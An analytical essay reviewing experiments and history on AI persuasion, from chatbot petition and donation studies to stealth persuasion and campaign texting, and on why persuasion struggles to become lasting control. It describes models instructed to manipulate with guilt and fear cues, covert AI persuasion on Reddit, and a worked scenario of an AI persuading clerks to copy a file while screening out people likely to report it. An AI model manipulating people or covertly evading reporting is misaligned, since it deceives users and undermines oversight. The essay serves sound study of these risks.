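People can agree with a statement without doing anything about it, so *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* tested whether chatbots could also get people to act. In two experiments, 14,779 British adults talked to an AI system about a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or pig welfare. To sign, they had to open a separate page, give their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. Compared with a neutral chat, the conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

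The effect was much smaller on a task that took more effort. Participants in the first experiment could raise money for the organisation by clicking a button up to 100 times. Those who had talked to the persuasive chatbot made 2.3 more clicks on average, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one of the eight petitions.

The conversations that changed the most opinions were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between effects on opinions and on signatures was 0.05 across the 15 versions of the chatbot in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few data points, the 95% confidence intervals are wide (about −0.5 to 0.5 and about −0.6 to 0.8), so a moderate relationship could still exist.

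All eight strategies increased the share of people who signed, and the differences between them were fairly small. Letting the model combine every technique raised the share by 23.7 percentage points, and helping people plan exactly when and how they would act raised it by 21.2. Giving facts about the issue raised it the least, by 16.2 points, even though facts were among the best ways to change opinions.

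The chatbots changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, but the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Getting a sympathiser to sign is useful to a campaigner, but it takes much less influence than getting an opponent to sign. The 19.7-point figure is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot can make people act against their existing views.

In the last experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade participants to give. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and Claude raised it by 21.3p. Claude persuaded somewhat more people to give, and those who gave donated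 more. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

### When the instructions are to manipulate

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, investments and health supplements. Some participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro after it had been given a hidden goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative techniques. Others talked to the same model with a hidden goal and a rule against deception, but no instructions to manipulate. A third group read cards that argued for one side.

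When the model was instructed to manipulate, 30.3% of its replies in the policy conversations contained a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to guilt or fear, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't. Another language model identified the cues, after the researchers had checked its judgements against those of human raters.

On policy, both versions of the chatbot changed beliefs and won petition signatures more often than the cards did. The version instructed to manipulate gave more than three times as many manipulative replies as the other, but their results did not differ significantly. In finance, the manipulative version was better at strengthening beliefs people already leaned towards, but not at reversing them. In health, it reversed beliefs more often than either the other version or the cards. The version without instructions to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs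 about supplements, perhaps because participants found it repetitive.

Among the individual cues, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while disparaging other groups and casting doubt on the listener's surroundings were associated with more. These are correlations, and a model might, for example, have appealed to guilt after a conversation had already started to go badly. The researchers also did not correct for the number of correlations they tested. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on nearly every measure, so findings from British volunteers may not hold elsewhere.

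### Whether the curves keep rising

These studies found that each extra point of persuasion tends to be harder to gain than the last, but none found a limit beyond which people could not be persuaded further.

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025) compared short messages by 24 models. Messages by the largest models were only slightly more persuasive than those by models a tenth of the size or less. Much of the difference came from whether a model could write coherently and stay on the subject, and models that already do both have little left to gain in this way. Size seems to matter somewhat more in conversations. But if each tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.6 points, going from the 10.6 points of a leading model in 2025 to 20 would take almost six such increases, or about 800,000 times as much computing power. A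 new training method could reach 20 points sooner, as the two versions of GPT-4o suggest.

Increasing the number of claims has a similar problem. Cutting AI from 37 claims to 12 reduced its effect by about 4.2 points. If the relationship is logarithmic, each doubling of the number of claims adds about 2.6 points. Adding ten points to AI's usual effect would then take about 540 claims in one conversation. At AI's usual 50 or so words per claim, the other person would have to read some 28,000 words, which takes about two hours at an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute.

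Participants already spend much of the conversation reading. Six or seven replies of 294 words come to about 1,900 words, which take eight minutes to read in a typical 14-minute conversation. A system that wrote a thousand times faster would gain nothing, because people would still read at the same speed. It could achieve more in the same reading time by making more claims per word or choosing better ones, but it would also have to avoid boring or overwhelming the participant.

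The attitude scale also limits how much persuasion an experiment can measure. Somebody who starts at 80 can't rise by more than 20 points. This may partly explain why AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among people who started fairly low on the scale but only 3.7 among people who started fairly high. People's attitudes may keep strengthening after they reach the top of the scale. Of two people who answer 100, one might be willing to sign a petition and the other to go to prison. An experiment that records only the number would miss this difference, so it couldn't detect unlimited persuasion even if it happened.

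The curves are therefore evidence that persuasion won't grow without bound just because models get bigger and faster. Every experiment here lasted a few minutes, so the curves can't rule out a different kind of persuader, particularly one that works over months and wins people's trust.

### Acting against one's own interest

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

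They argued that tests of persuasion usually leave out self-interest, and so don't show that AI could talk people into doing something dangerous. In many tests, participants only have to say whether they believe something. In others the cost is small. For example, participants can give up a £20 bonus to charity, which many would do happily without being deceived.

Later experiments have not settled the matter. AI clearly outperformed trained canvassers at raising donations, but a person who gives 40p to Save the Children probably approves of doing so. Signing a petition she already supports is even less of a sacrifice. The investment task in Akbulut and colleagues' studies comes closer, because participants believed they were risking part of a real bonus on a strategy the chatbot had promoted. They did so more often after talking to the chatbot than after reading the cards. But that study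 had no human persuaders, so it can't be used to compare AI with trained humans. When the same researchers asked people to give up a bonus for a trial of a supplement, the chatbots did no better than the cards.

Critics of the prediction can reply that it sets the wrong test, because a persuader seldom needs people to harm themselves knowingly. Fraud victims usually believe they are about to make money, so the fraudster only has to mislead them about what is in their interest, and the experiments show that people are poor at spotting false claims in a fluent conversation. A persuader may also need only easy acts, such as voting, if enough people perform them. Finally, ethics committees rightly stop researchers from talking volunteers into serious harm, which partly explains the lack of dramatic results.

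These replies show that people could do damage with persuasion even if Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is right, but not that the prediction is wrong. Someone who gives away 20p after a ten-minute chat may still refuse to hand over a password, and she has much more reason to check what she hears when the stakes are high. The effects on petition signing and small gifts of money are therefore probably larger than the effect the same conversation would have on a serious decision, though nobody knows by how much.

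### How developers classify the risk

Leading developers have interpreted this evidence differently. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks from its models, originally tracked persuasion alongside dangers such as cyberattacks. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories and said it would address it through its rules for model behavior, its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

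In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a critical capability level, a threshold at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. A model reaches this level if people could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Akbulut and colleagues describe the methods the company used to assess Gemini 3 Pro for this kind of risk. They measured small changes in belief and small sums of money because deliberately causing serious harm would have been unethical. Anyone applying the threshold therefore has to judge how far those results extend to decisions that matter much more.

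## From one conversation to a whole population

Researchers who run an experiment supply the audience. A persuader who wants to move a whole country has to find her own, and her total influence is roughly

people reached × effect on each × share of the effect that lasts − what rivals undo.

Suppose a campaign writes to a million voters. If 2% read the message, 10% of those readers change their minds and 40% of the changes last until polling day, the campaign gains 800 votes. A rival who does the same may win most of them back. Without a rival, a message that converted every reader would gain 8,000 votes, while getting half the voters to read the original message would gain 20,000.

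*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. An ordinary message with a huge audience therefore usually has more effect than a very persuasive one with an ordinary audience. Campaign adverts fit this pattern. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues analysed 146 experiments that campaigns had run on their own adverts and found only small differences in how well the adverts worked.

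The formula is approximate because its terms affect each other. People who choose to listen may be easier to persuade than people who don't, and those who are persuaded may persuade their friends. A very persuasive speaker can also use her skill to attract an audience, which is the main weakness in treating skill and exposure as separate.

### The persuasion rate

Studies of persuasion outside the laboratory are hard to compare, because some messages reach nearly everyone in the study and others reach hardly anyone. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, put them on a common scale with the persuasion rate. This is the percentage of people who change their behaviour, among those who receive the message and aren't already doing what it asks:

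f = 100 × (y₁ − y₂)/(e₁ − e₂) × 1/(1 − y₀).

Here y₁ and y₂ are the shares of the treatment and comparison groups who take the action being studied, e₁ and e₂ are the shares who receive the message, and y₀ is the share who would take the action without any message. Where researchers can't observe y₀, they use y₂ instead.

In 1998, for example, canvassers in New Haven knocked on doors to encourage people to vote. Turnout was 47.2% among the people they tried to reach and 44.8% in the comparison group, a difference of 2.4 percentage points. But the canvassers spoke to only 27.9% of the people on their lists, and 44.8% would have voted anyway. The persuasion rate is therefore 100 × 0.024/(0.279 × 0.552), or 15.6%. By this measure the canvassers were quite persuasive, winning over about one in six of the non-voters they met, even though they raised turnout by only 2.4 points.

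Two television stations show how much exposure matters. When Fox News became available on American cable systems, it persuaded an estimated 11.6% of the viewers it could have won over to vote Republican, but it reached only an extra 3.7% of people, and the Republican share of the vote was about 0.4 points higher where it was available. In Russia's 1999 election, the independent station NTV had a lower persuasion rate, 7.7%. It reached an extra 47% of people, and parties opposed to Putin won 17.0% of the vote where viewers could receive it and 10.7% where they couldn't. (The calculation for vote shares is slightly more complicated than the formula above.)

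*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the usual formula for the persuasion rate often overstates the share of people whom a message persuades. This can happen because the formula uses the whole population to estimate how many people are left to persuade, and those who open the door to a canvasser may differ from that population. DellaVigna and Gentzkow also warn that the rate is an average, so it doesn't show what one more message would achieve.

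### Campaigns that changed few votes

In American general elections, one more campaign message seems to have almost no effect. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold. The average effect on which candidate people chose was zero in both sets.

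Kalla and Broockman did find exceptions. Campaigns sometimes persuaded people months before an election, but the effect faded before they voted. Campaigns also had some success against opponents who had taken unusually unpopular positions, when they worked hard to find the voters who would care. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* describes how the group Working America ran early experiments to find out which voters were persuadable. In one state's presidential race, choosing voters this way gained the group 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing them by polls and intuition.

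Campaign adverts have a very small effect on voters. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign, in which about 34,000 people watched real adverts. The average advert changed a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or just over one point on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect was similarly small regardless of the advert's sponsor, message or audience.

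Peter Selb and Simon Munzert (2018) found that Hitler's speeches had a negligible effect on the Nazi vote, even though this is a case where we would expect campaigning to work. They compared places where he spoke with similar places where he didn't, across five national elections before the dictatorship. The exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932, which followed a very short, intense and one-sided campaign, and which Hitler lost anyway. The speeches are therefore poor evidence that a great orator can persuade a nation to elect him, though they may still have mattered in other ways, for example by holding the party together or winning him allies.

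These experiments mostly measure what happens when a campaign adds one more leaflet or visit to a contest in which both sides are already spending heavily. Their average effect of zero is good evidence that a newcomer using ordinary methods will find it hard to gain much in such a contest. It doesn't show that political persuasion is powerless, since a side that stopped campaigning altogether might lose a lot of votes.

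### Radio under two regimes

Radio has sometimes had larger effects. Maja Adena and colleagues (2015) compared parts of Germany with good and bad radio reception. While the Weimar government controlled political news on the radio, support for the Nazis grew more slowly where people could listen. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and his government took over the broadcasts, and by the election five weeks later the effect had reversed. Under the Nazis, radio also helped the party recruit members and encouraged people to denounce Jews to the authorities. But the propaganda worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism, and it backfired where antisemitism had historically been weak.

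In Rwanda in 1994, the radio station RTLM encouraged listeners to attack the Tutsi minority. David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared villages that could receive the station with villages where hills blocked the signal. He estimated that the broadcasts accounted for about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of participation in the genocide. The broadcasts seem to have increased militia violence more by spreading it to neighbouring villages than by influencing listeners directly.

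The political scientist Scott Straus had argued in 2007 that people exaggerated the station's role. The times and places of the killings didn't match the broadcasts well, and few of the perpetrators he interviewed gave the radio as their reason for taking part. Most said that other men had recruited them in person. Reception is also an imperfect measure of listening, because many households had no radio. The two accounts are closer than they look, because if Yanagizawa-Drott is right, about 90% of the participation would have happened without the station, and the spread between villages suggests that much of the station's influence passed through personal contact.

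Some of these effects came from coordination, backed by force and rewards, rather than from persuasion. In Nazi Germany, joining the ruling party could help someone's career, and a person who denounced a neighbour could rely on the police to act. In Rwanda, soldiers and local officials organised killings on the ground. A broadcast could also coordinate listeners by telling them what the authorities wanted and what their neighbours were likely to do, as a radio announcement does during a coup.

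NTV won votes for parties that opposed the Russian government, so state backing can't be the whole explanation. In all these cases, listeners had few other sources. NTV offered news that state television didn't, German radio carried one side at a time, and even Hitler's speeches helped him a little when the campaign was one-sided. In the formula, this means that rivals undid less of the effect. Most of the stations also reached a large audience for months or years. A chatbot that competes with newspapers, friends and rival chatbots for its users' attention is in a much weaker position, unless its ability to hold a conversation makes up for that.

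### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) is the best test so far of chatbot persuasion in ordinary use. This preregistered field experiment randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

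Eight weeks of stealth persuasion changed people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation changed them by 0.36, over ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effect was 1 percentage point for stealth persuasion and 21 for the open conversation.

The effect of stealth persuasion is too small for a study this size to measure precisely. If the groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a standard error of about 0.04 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier views would reduce that, but the true effect could still easily be zero or twice the estimate. Even twice the estimate would be far below the effect of the open conversation.

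The gap has two plausible explanations. Most people don't often ask a chatbot about economic policy, so the stealthy chatbot may have had few chances to argue. When it did get a chance, it had to slip its argument into an answer about something else, so it couldn't provide the long series of facts that seems to make chatbots persuasive. If the main problem was a lack of opportunity, stealth persuasion might work much better on subjects that people ask about often, such as health or what to buy.

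Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This argument is convincing for political subjects that users seldom raise, but less so for a user who asks a chatbot how to vote, since she started the conversation herself. Even a one-point effect could matter if it were real and the chatbot had enough users. In a population of 100 million, it would change the answers of a million people, most of whom might never notice.

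Eight weeks may also be too short to detect a slow build-up. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, found that the effect of a short article or video clip could last for up to a week. They also concluded that an experiment to measure how repeated exposures add up would need an unrealistic number of participants. So nobody knows what a chatbot could achieve by favoring the same side for ten years. Kalla's result makes a rapid build-up unlikely, at least for this kind of persuasion.

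### What a persuaded voter costs

A persuader can pay to reach people, so the cost of each changed mind matters. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) first showed people either a chatbot or a three-minute video of a teacher. Both argued that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. Support rose by about 13 percentage points with both, and about 5 points remained five weeks later.

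They then tried to recruit people to talk to the chatbot outside a survey. They bought adverts from Meta, the owner of Facebook, and in a second round they offered $1 to anyone who talked to it. They compared the results with the cost of recruiting on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, and of showing video adverts on YouTube.

| Method | Cost per conversation or viewing | Estimated cost per vote | Estimated votes at full scale |
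|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | $100 | 21,000 from 42 million viewers |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta users | $3.68 | $74 | Not estimated |
| Chatbot, Meta users offered $1 | $2.64 | $53 | 57,000 from 130 million viewers |
| Chatbot, Prolific users | $2.39 | $48 | 5,500 from 110,000 users |

Chen and colleagues got these figures by dividing the cost of a conversation by the lasting 5-point effect. At $2.39 each, 20 conversations cost about $48 and produce one lasting change. These "votes" are changes of opinion about tuition fees, and few people would switch parties over that issue.

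The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because of one assumption. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would remain outside a survey, where nobody has to pay attention. The median answer was 14%, but the calculation uses the lowest answer, 1%, for the video and 100% for the chatbot. With the median answer, an advert would have a lasting effect of 0.7 points and each vote would cost about $7, far less than with any of the chatbot methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the people they recruited on Prolific seemed more willing to engage than those from Meta.

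Language models have become more persuasive since then. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* found in two experiments, with 19,145 people in total, that newer models were more persuasive than standard campaign adverts. If a chatbot's lasting effect tripled to 15 points, the cost of a vote would fall to between $16 and $25. But finding people to talk to it would be just as hard. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advert offering $1, only 73 (under 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages.

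These prices therefore can't be scaled up to a whole country. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts in the 2026 midterms, according to Tadepalli. At $48 to $74 per vote, that would buy 2.5 to 3.9 million votes. But Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the paid Meta advert to half of all American adults would win 57,000 votes, because nearly everybody would ignore it.

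### Texting voters in the 2026 midterms

Some campaigns used chatbots to text with voters in 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Vector Political, a Democratic firm that said it had sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 per 100 texts. The rate was slightly higher for Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia. His campaign sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people had a conversation with the chatbot, or about 1.7 per 100 texts.

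A rough calculation shows how many votes 35,000 conversations might change. David Rand told the news agency AFP that after talking to a chatbot about the 2024 presidential election, about one in 25 American participants said they would switch their vote. He added that about a third of the persuasive effect remained after a month (Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025)). If Vector's conversations worked equally well and voting intentions faded at the same rate, the number of people still persuaded after a month would be

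35,000 × 1/25 × 1/3 ≈ 470,

or one for every 6,400 texts. The corresponding switching rate in Canada and Poland was about one in ten, which would give nearly 1,200.

Both figures are probably too high. Many of the people who reply to a Democratic campaign are already Democrats, so there is no vote to switch, and a voter who sends one annoyed reply hasn't had the sort of conversation experiment participants have. As Rand pointed out, saying how you would vote is also different from voting. On the other hand, voters know much less about most congressional candidates than about Trump and Harris, so they may be easier to persuade. A few hundred switched votes can also decide an election, as in 2000, when George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. But Vector's conversations were spread across its clients' campaigns, and nobody can be sure in advance which contest will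 be that close.

The texts may be more useful for finding out what voters think. Convos.ai, another company that supplies these chatbots, scores each voter's support for the candidate from 0 to 100, so the campaign knows whom to contact again. Parsi's campaign received every conversation, and he phoned many of the people who disagreed with him. Chatbots could gain votes without persuading anybody themselves if they help a campaign send its human canvassers to the right doors.

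### Where is all the AI persuasion?

Tadepalli argues that AI persuasion works in experiments but not in the real world. He points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated adverts in the midterms and lost badly. If the adverts had changed many minds, he would expect Republicans to have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He adds that very few voters talked to the chatbots that texted them.

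The election results are weak evidence for this. An AI-generated advert is a fixed message, so we can learn little from its failure about what the same technology can do in conversation. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the adverts. Successful adverts also wouldn't necessarily make a party beat its polls. If an advert persuades someone in September, a pollster who calls her in October will record her new opinion. Polls also miss by several points for other reasons, such as pollsters misjudging who will turn out.

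The effects of chatbots would also have been too small to see in the election result. If a hundred firms had each matched Vector's estimated 470 votes, they would have changed 47,000 votes in an electorate of around 100 million. We can't tell from an election result whether a chatbot is highly persuasive but reaches few people, or doesn't persuade anyone. Kalla's experiment is much better evidence for Tadepalli's view, because it had a comparison group and people used the chatbot as they ordinarily would.

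Tadepalli also reports that of the 1.7% who responded to one campaign's chatbot, only 10% to 20% stayed for an hour or more, combining two figures that CBS News gives for different groups. The 1.7% comes from Parsi's campaign, while the 10% to 20% is a Vector partner's figure for people who reply. If the partner is right, between 3,500 and 7,000 people stayed in a conversation with Vector's chatbots for at least an hour, several times longer than a typical experiment, though they presumably spent part of that time waiting for replies.

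Covert influence operations are Tadepalli's other main example. OpenAI's first report on them, in 2024, described five operations that had used its models. None scored above 2 on a six-step scale of how far an operation spreads. Many such operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Earlier operations without AI also struggled. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) studied the Russian accounts that posted on Twitter before the 2016 American election. About 70% of exposures to these accounts were concentrated among 1% of users, mostly strong Republicans, and they found no sign that exposure changed attitudes or votes.

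These failures suggest that a lack of text never held propagandists back. They don't show much about skilled persuaders, because fake accounts mostly post short messages to strangers rather than hold conversations. The sample may also be misleading. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and careless ones are presumably easier to catch. But an operation that influenced millions of people would be hard to hide completely, so it seems unlikely that many large successes have gone unnoticed.

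At least one attempt outside the laboratory did persuade people. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to post 1,783 comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Users gave the accounts 137 marks for changing someone's view, or about one for every 13 comments (The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*). The researchers hadn't asked the forum's users or moderators for permission, and abandoned the study after a public outcry. So Tadepalli goes too far when he says persuasion in studies doesn't translate into the real world at all. But everybody who started a discussion there had asked for counterarguments, which fits his explanation that AI persuades people who have agreed to listen.

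Simon makes a more careful version of the argument. He accepts that AI can persuade and has made persuasion very cheap, but says that getting people's attention is difficult and changing views they already hold is harder still. He thinks these bottlenecks will limit AI's persuasive power "for the foreseeable future". The evidence for the first bottleneck is strong. With both texts and Meta adverts, only one or two people in a hundred started a conversation. The evidence for the second is less clear, because in experiments AI systems do change the minds of people who disagree with them, at least for a while. Both bottlenecks also depend on what people use AI systems for, so they could change.

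### What might remove the bottleneck

People already choose to spend a lot of time with chatbots. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six of the leading ones had a combined 121 million daily users in March 2025. A persuader who could influence those conversations wouldn't need to send anyone a text. (Owning the chatbot is a source of power in its own right.) But Kalla's experiment suggests that influencing them isn't enough, because users must also raise the right subject or accept it when the chatbot does.

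Relationships might make that easier. *Artificial Influence* (2023) argues that AI systems could form personal connections with their users and draw on them to persuade, giving the example of Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot. If such a system spoke to millions of people directly, it might change mass opinion quickly, since its message wouldn't have to spread from person to person. A user who enjoys talking to her companion every evening may not mind if it brings up an election. Chen and colleagues also expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them, though they note that long relationships would be expensive for a campaign to maintain.

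A persuader could also pay for attention. Paying 130 million Americans $20 each for one conversation would cost $2.6 billion, which some billionaires could afford. If everybody accepted and 5% changed their minds for at least a month, the persuader would gain 6.5 million people at $400 each. But most of the plan's power comes from the money. A campaign on that scale would also be impossible to hide, so opponents would have plenty of time to respond.

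Public dislike may limit the reach of AI persuasion. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) described different kinds of campaign contact to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. In both countries, people found contact less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom if it was openly persuasive or came from an AI system. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it and were more inclined to avoid future contact.

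These were reactions to a description, and people don't always act on such reactions. The dislike of AI was consistent on five of the six measures, but not on willingness to take part. Voters might disapprove of campaign chatbots and still talk to them. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns told CBS News that some voters who won't talk to a canvasser at the door may be willing to talk to a chatbot.

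People could also start to seek out the persuasion themselves. Someone who already relies on an AI system to choose her phone contract and check her tax return might well ask it how to vote, and she would read the whole answer. The system would have her attention without having become any more persuasive. But her neighbour might ask a different system and get the opposite advice, and much of the effect on the election would then cancel out. Most people would have to rely on systems that lean the same way for AI advice to push a country in one direction.

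## From agreement to lasting control

Even if rule rests on opinion, as Hume argued, a ruler needs people to act on that opinion day after day. In the river town, the speaker who has persuaded every official still has no wall. The officials must find money, hire people and keep paying for repairs after some of them have retired. The main argument that persuasion can't reliably bring control is about problems of this kind, and it allows that she may be able to change anybody's mind. It has five premises:

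1. Most large outcomes need many people to do their part.
2. Plans lose accuracy as people pass them on.
3. People who have agreed to a plan still have aims of their own, and they go on listening to others.
4. Nobody can foresee very well what many people will do over a long period.
5. Other people adapt to a persuader once they notice her.

If all five premises hold, a speaker could persuade everyone she talks to and still not get the result she wanted, or get it and then lose it. But each premise has exceptions, which a clever persuader would look for.

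### Many hands

Suppose a plan needs ten people, and each will do their part with probability 0.9. If their failures are independent, all ten will do so 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and with twenty people this falls to 12%. A better persuader can raise that 12% to 82% by making each of the twenty 99% reliable. But people also fail for reasons that persuasion can't change, such as illness or a missing permit.

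Time has a similar effect. If the council has a 95% chance of paying for the wall's upkeep each year, it has only a 21% chance of paying for thirty years in a row. The wall might survive one missed budget, though, and some outcomes need hardly any upkeep. A persuader who wants something that is hard to undo needs people to cooperate only once. For example, if the council sells the riverside land to a developer, a later council can't easily get it back.

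Assuming independence may also understate the plan's chance of success. If all ten people are waiting for the same grant, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance that all of them succeed could be close to 90%.

The persuader can also recruit a backup for each of the ten jobs. Each job then gets done 99% of the time, and all ten get done 90% of the time. But this takes twenty people instead of ten, any of whom might talk. It also works only for jobs that more than one person can do, which rules out the mayor's, since the town has only one.

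Being able to try many people helps most when only one of them needs to agree. Suppose 300 clerks can each open a certain file, and an AI system tries to persuade each of them to copy it, which it could do in an afternoon. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one clerk agrees is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%.

The clerks who refuse may tell someone, though. Suppose 5% of refusals lead to a report, and that the first report puts an end to the scheme. Each attempt then has a 1% chance of success and a 4.95% chance of producing a report (0.99 × 0.05). The chance that a success comes before the first report is

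0.01/(0.01 + 0.0495) ≈ 17%.

The persuader has an even chance only if no more than about one refuser in a hundred reports her. She could contact all 300 clerks at once, so that a report from one couldn't stop her from reaching the rest. That would restore the 95% chance, but she should expect about 15 reports by the evening. Those reports may come too late to matter if the clerk needs only five minutes to copy the file, but they will probably ruin the plan if she needs his help for a year. A skilled persuader might also begin with harmless questions and drop anyone who seemed likely to object, which would leave most of the clerks with nothing to report.

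### Losses down the chain

The economist Oliver Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, asked what stops firms from growing without limit. His answer was that the people at the top gradually lose control. He defined control as the fraction, a, of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If a is the same at every step and the hierarchy has n levels, the fraction that survives to the bottom is

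A = aⁿ⁻¹.

If 90% of a plan survives each handoff from manager to subordinate (a = 0.9), 53% survives the six handoffs in a firm with seven levels. Seven levels are enough to direct a million workers if every manager has ten subordinates. Managers with smaller teams can supervise more closely, but the firm then needs more levels. With five subordinates per manager, a plan needs nine handoffs to reach a million workers, and only 39% of it survives. If closer supervision raises a to 0.95, 63% survives.

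Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed stories and drawings along a chain. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) describes one chain in which eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing, and an owl became a recognisable cat. People in these chains were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important. Williamson concluded that control loss happens even when subordinates fully share their superior's aims. A persuader who had converted an entire hierarchy would therefore still lose some control as instructions passed down it.

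Reports sent up to her degrade in the same way, so she might not find out. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn call an organisation uncontrollable when the person at the top knows too little to work out what is going wrong. They use a computer simulation to argue that every organisation eventually reaches this point, even if nothing around it changes. A simulation can make that plausible but can't prove it for every real organisation.

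The formula assumes that nothing restores what a plan loses as it passes from person to person. If all eighteen people had copied the original owl, it would not have turned into a cat. A written plan likewise lets everyone work from the original. A machine that could talk directly to a million workers would go further, because the plan would change hands once instead of six times, and 90% of it would survive. This is a serious weakness in the second premise. But soldiers and clerks take orders from particular people, and a chatbot that bypassed those people would have to convince the soldiers and clerks to ignore them.

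How much control is lost on the way down also depends on what the person at the top wants to control. *The Transmission of Control Through Organizational Hierarchy* analysed 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments. Control over what people produced passed through three levels with relatively little loss, while control over how they behaved at work showed almost no consistency from one level to the next. So a persuader who wants 10,000 leaflets delivered has a better chance than one who needs each volunteer to say the right thing on the doorstep.

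Organisations can also try to reduce the control lost between levels. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* used Williamson's model to simulate remedies such as mentoring and a second, parallel hierarchy, in organisations with between 3 and 11 levels. If a second hierarchy sends an independent message down at each step, and each of the two messages is right 90% of the time, at least one is right 99% of the time. Six such steps would preserve 94% of the plan, but only if people who receive two different instructions know which one to believe.

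### People with their own aims

Economists call the person who wants something done the principal and the person who is supposed to do it the agent. The agent usually has different aims from the principal and knows things the principal doesn't, including how carefully he is working. A contractor may sincerely believe that a town needs a wall and still fill the middle with cheap clay, where nobody will look, because he also wants to save money for his daughter's wedding.

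Suppose the cheap clay saves him an amount c, an inspector catches him with probability m, and he pays a fine f if caught. If money is all he cares about, he does the job properly when

m × f ≥ c.

If a man would save £10,000 by cheating and the fine is £100,000, the town needs at least a one in ten chance of catching him to deter him. A persuader who has only words can't fine him, but she can try to make him feel so guilty about cheating that saving £10,000 isn't worth it. Unlike an inspection, guilt can deter him even when nobody is checking.

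Some people do have consciences like that, and talk can strengthen them. But employers, armies and churches have had centuries to replace wages, inspectors and punishments with persuasion, and they still use all three. This is good evidence that human persuaders can't make agents reliable without excessive effort or expense. It is weaker evidence about a persuader far better than any human, because nobody has been able to try one.

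Even a willing agent may do only some of what the principal asks. The economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1951 that a worker lets his boss choose his tasks, but only within an "area of acceptance". A follower's devotion presumably has limits too. A man who would march for the wall might refuse to forge a survey for it, and the persuader may not find out until she asks.

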